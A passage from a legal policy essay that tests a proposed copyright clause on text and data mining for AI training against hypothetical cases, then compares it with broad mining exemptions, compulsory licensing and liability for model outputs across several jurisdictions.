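> 5. The person must keep a log of who opens the copies. Without a reliable log, a court must presume that people read the works for their own sake, unless the person proves otherwise.
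> 6. A person has lawful access if they are entitled to read the work, whatever they plan to do with it, and have no good reason to believe that the copy is pirated. No contract term may prevent analysis that this section permits.

In variant A, the firm has lawful access but probably no record from before it made the copies. Even if it had written one, it would have to explain why a genre classifier needs a million books. Training a large language model would be a more plausible purpose, but staff still couldn't read the books. The firm could try to keep the files by recording a new training run every month, but it would gain little if nobody could open them to read. Its remaining option is to falsify the log, which would replace a doubtful legal argument with a lie that any former employee could expose.

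The firm in variant B fails paragraph 6, whatever model it trains. A developer who received pirated books under a convincing false licence may pass it. Paragraph 6 would also exclude a scholar who studies pirate libraries, so a real statute might copy Singapore's exception for listed purposes.

In variant C, the non-profit may copy the books for its own project, regardless of its funding. It may share them with the firm only if the firm helps with the analysis. The firm must then delete them, and it infringes copyright if its employees read them in the meantime. The firm could still use a trained model that the non-profit releases, because the clause applies only to copies. Whether authors should be paid in that case depends on how the profits of AI should be shared, not on how research is defined.

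Suppose a university team wants to trace how English novels described illness over a century. It has lawful access to 5,000 novels, some funding from a health company, and a contractor to correct the scanned text. It writes a two-page plan, copies the novels to a server that logs access, and sends reviewers the files they need. The team qualifies, and if the results suggest a second study about food, it can use the same files after adding a dated paragraph to the plan.

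The clause would still inconvenience this team. A researcher who becomes curious about one novel would have to borrow it from the library, since reading the research copy for interest would be an infringement. Reviewers in several countries would have to delete their copies, and someone would have to check that they did. These are modest burdens for a university with an IT department, but an independent scholar may not know how to keep a reliable log.

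The test is weak on retrieval, because a chatbot that answers questions from the stored books arguably performs computational analysis every time someone uses it, and its answers could replace some of the books. A full statute would need a limit on what such a system may show, perhaps like the "minor part" rule in Japan's Article 47-5.

### The case against stricter tests

The best argument against such a clause is that every honest user would have to write plans and keep logs to prevent gaming that may be rare or nonexistent. If a firm did try it, its reading copies would already be hard to defend under existing law.

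Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, argues that the lawful-access requirement can make the EU's research exception unworkable. The requirement was meant to ensure that researchers act in good faith, but it makes them ask for access, for instance by subscribing to a service. The owner can then set legal and technical terms, and may get around a right that contracts aren't supposed to override. In Britain, the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014) confirms that researchers must still buy subscriptions, even though contract terms that prohibit mining are unenforceable.

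Researchers in the British consultation made the related complaint that "lawful access" was ambiguous, and they worried that cautious readings would stop legitimate work. These complaints don't show how many projects failed, and Szkalej's point is partly about how the rule could operate. But the mechanism is plausible, because a university librarian has little reason to risk a lawsuit over one doctoral project.

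Szkalej also describes a change in how the EU Court of Justice reads exceptions. In a 2011 case about satellite broadcasts of football, the Court held that exceptions must be interpreted in a way that keeps them effective and respects their purpose. Researchers could cite this holding against a publisher whose access terms make mining impractical. It also gives drafters a reason to write limits into the text rather than rely on courts to read a loose exemption narrowly.

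The Singapore Academy of Law makes a similar argument about technical safeguards, such as compulsory measures to stop models reproducing their training data. It fears that these would disadvantage smaller developers and be out of date by the time legislators adopted them. The argument is weaker against a rule about who may read the files, because that rule doesn't depend on how models work.

These objections seem strong enough to justify dropping the more burdensome parts of the clause in some settings. The ban on other uses burdens honest users little and prevents most of the gaming. Record-keeping duties and presumptions are easier to justify for someone who copies a million books than for someone who copies fifty, although any fixed cut-off would tempt firms to split their collections to stay below it.

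### Alternatives to purpose tests

One alternative to a purpose test is an exemption that covers mining for any purpose. Companies could mine any work they had lawful access to, so they would have no reason to route the copying through a research body. The British government considered this and a version that let rightsholders opt out, which it originally preferred. In March 2026 it announced that it no longer preferred the opt-out version and wouldn't take the broader exemption forward at this time. In responses to its consultation, 3% had supported the opt-out version and 81% wanted licensing in all cases, though most responses came from the creative industries and many followed templates.

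The UK Government expected a broad exemption to bring developers the most benefit, but also to pose the greatest risk to licensing income and push more material behind paywalls. It is now gathering evidence on a narrower exemption for science or other public benefits, which might cover analytical tools but exclude models that generate competing works. That distinction would protect musicians from a music generator, but it would not address the e-book firm's classifier, which is an analytical tool, unless the exemption also restricted other uses of the copies.

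Other governments are still deciding. Australia ruled out a text-mining exception in October 2025, but a year later IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported a leaked plan for an opt-out system.

A very broad mining exemption gives someone who wants to read the works more reason to label their copying as mining, because more copying qualifies. Singapore's exemption, the model for the British report's broad option, still forbids using the copies for anything else. A legislature could avoid separating mining from other uses only by exempting copies kept for reading as well, and publishers would then have trouble selling e-books at all.

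Another possibility is a compulsory blanket licence, which would let developers train on all lawfully accessed works in return for royalties. A December 2025 working paper from India's government proposed one. Developers would pay when they commercialised their systems, and a government agency would collect the money for distribution through collecting societies. Authors would then be paid even if the training began at a university, which no purpose test can guarantee.

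Setting a price would be difficult. The UK Government doubts that owners and developers would agree on a fair rate, and notes that many of them prefer exclusive deals. Developers could also game the scheme in a new way. If royalties depend on commercialising a system, a developer owes nothing for a token model it never markets. The e-book firm could claim the blanket licence, pay no royalty and keep its library. A fee for each work copied would prevent that, but the university team would then have to pay for 5,000 novels just to count the words in them.

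The last alternative is to leave training unrestricted and hold developers liable for what their models produce. Like Biga, the Singapore Academy of Law looks for protection at the output stage, and suggests that infringement actions may be the right way to deal with infringing outputs. Courts can compare an output with the original, which is much easier than working out why somebody copied it. But authors whose books were used to train a competing model would get nothing unless its output copied their expression.

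To cover the e-book firm's library, legislators would have to count it as output whenever the firm shows a stored work to a person. This would regulate much the same thing as Japan's rule on enjoyment, and a court would again have to decide whether an engineer who opened a novel was checking the file or reading it.
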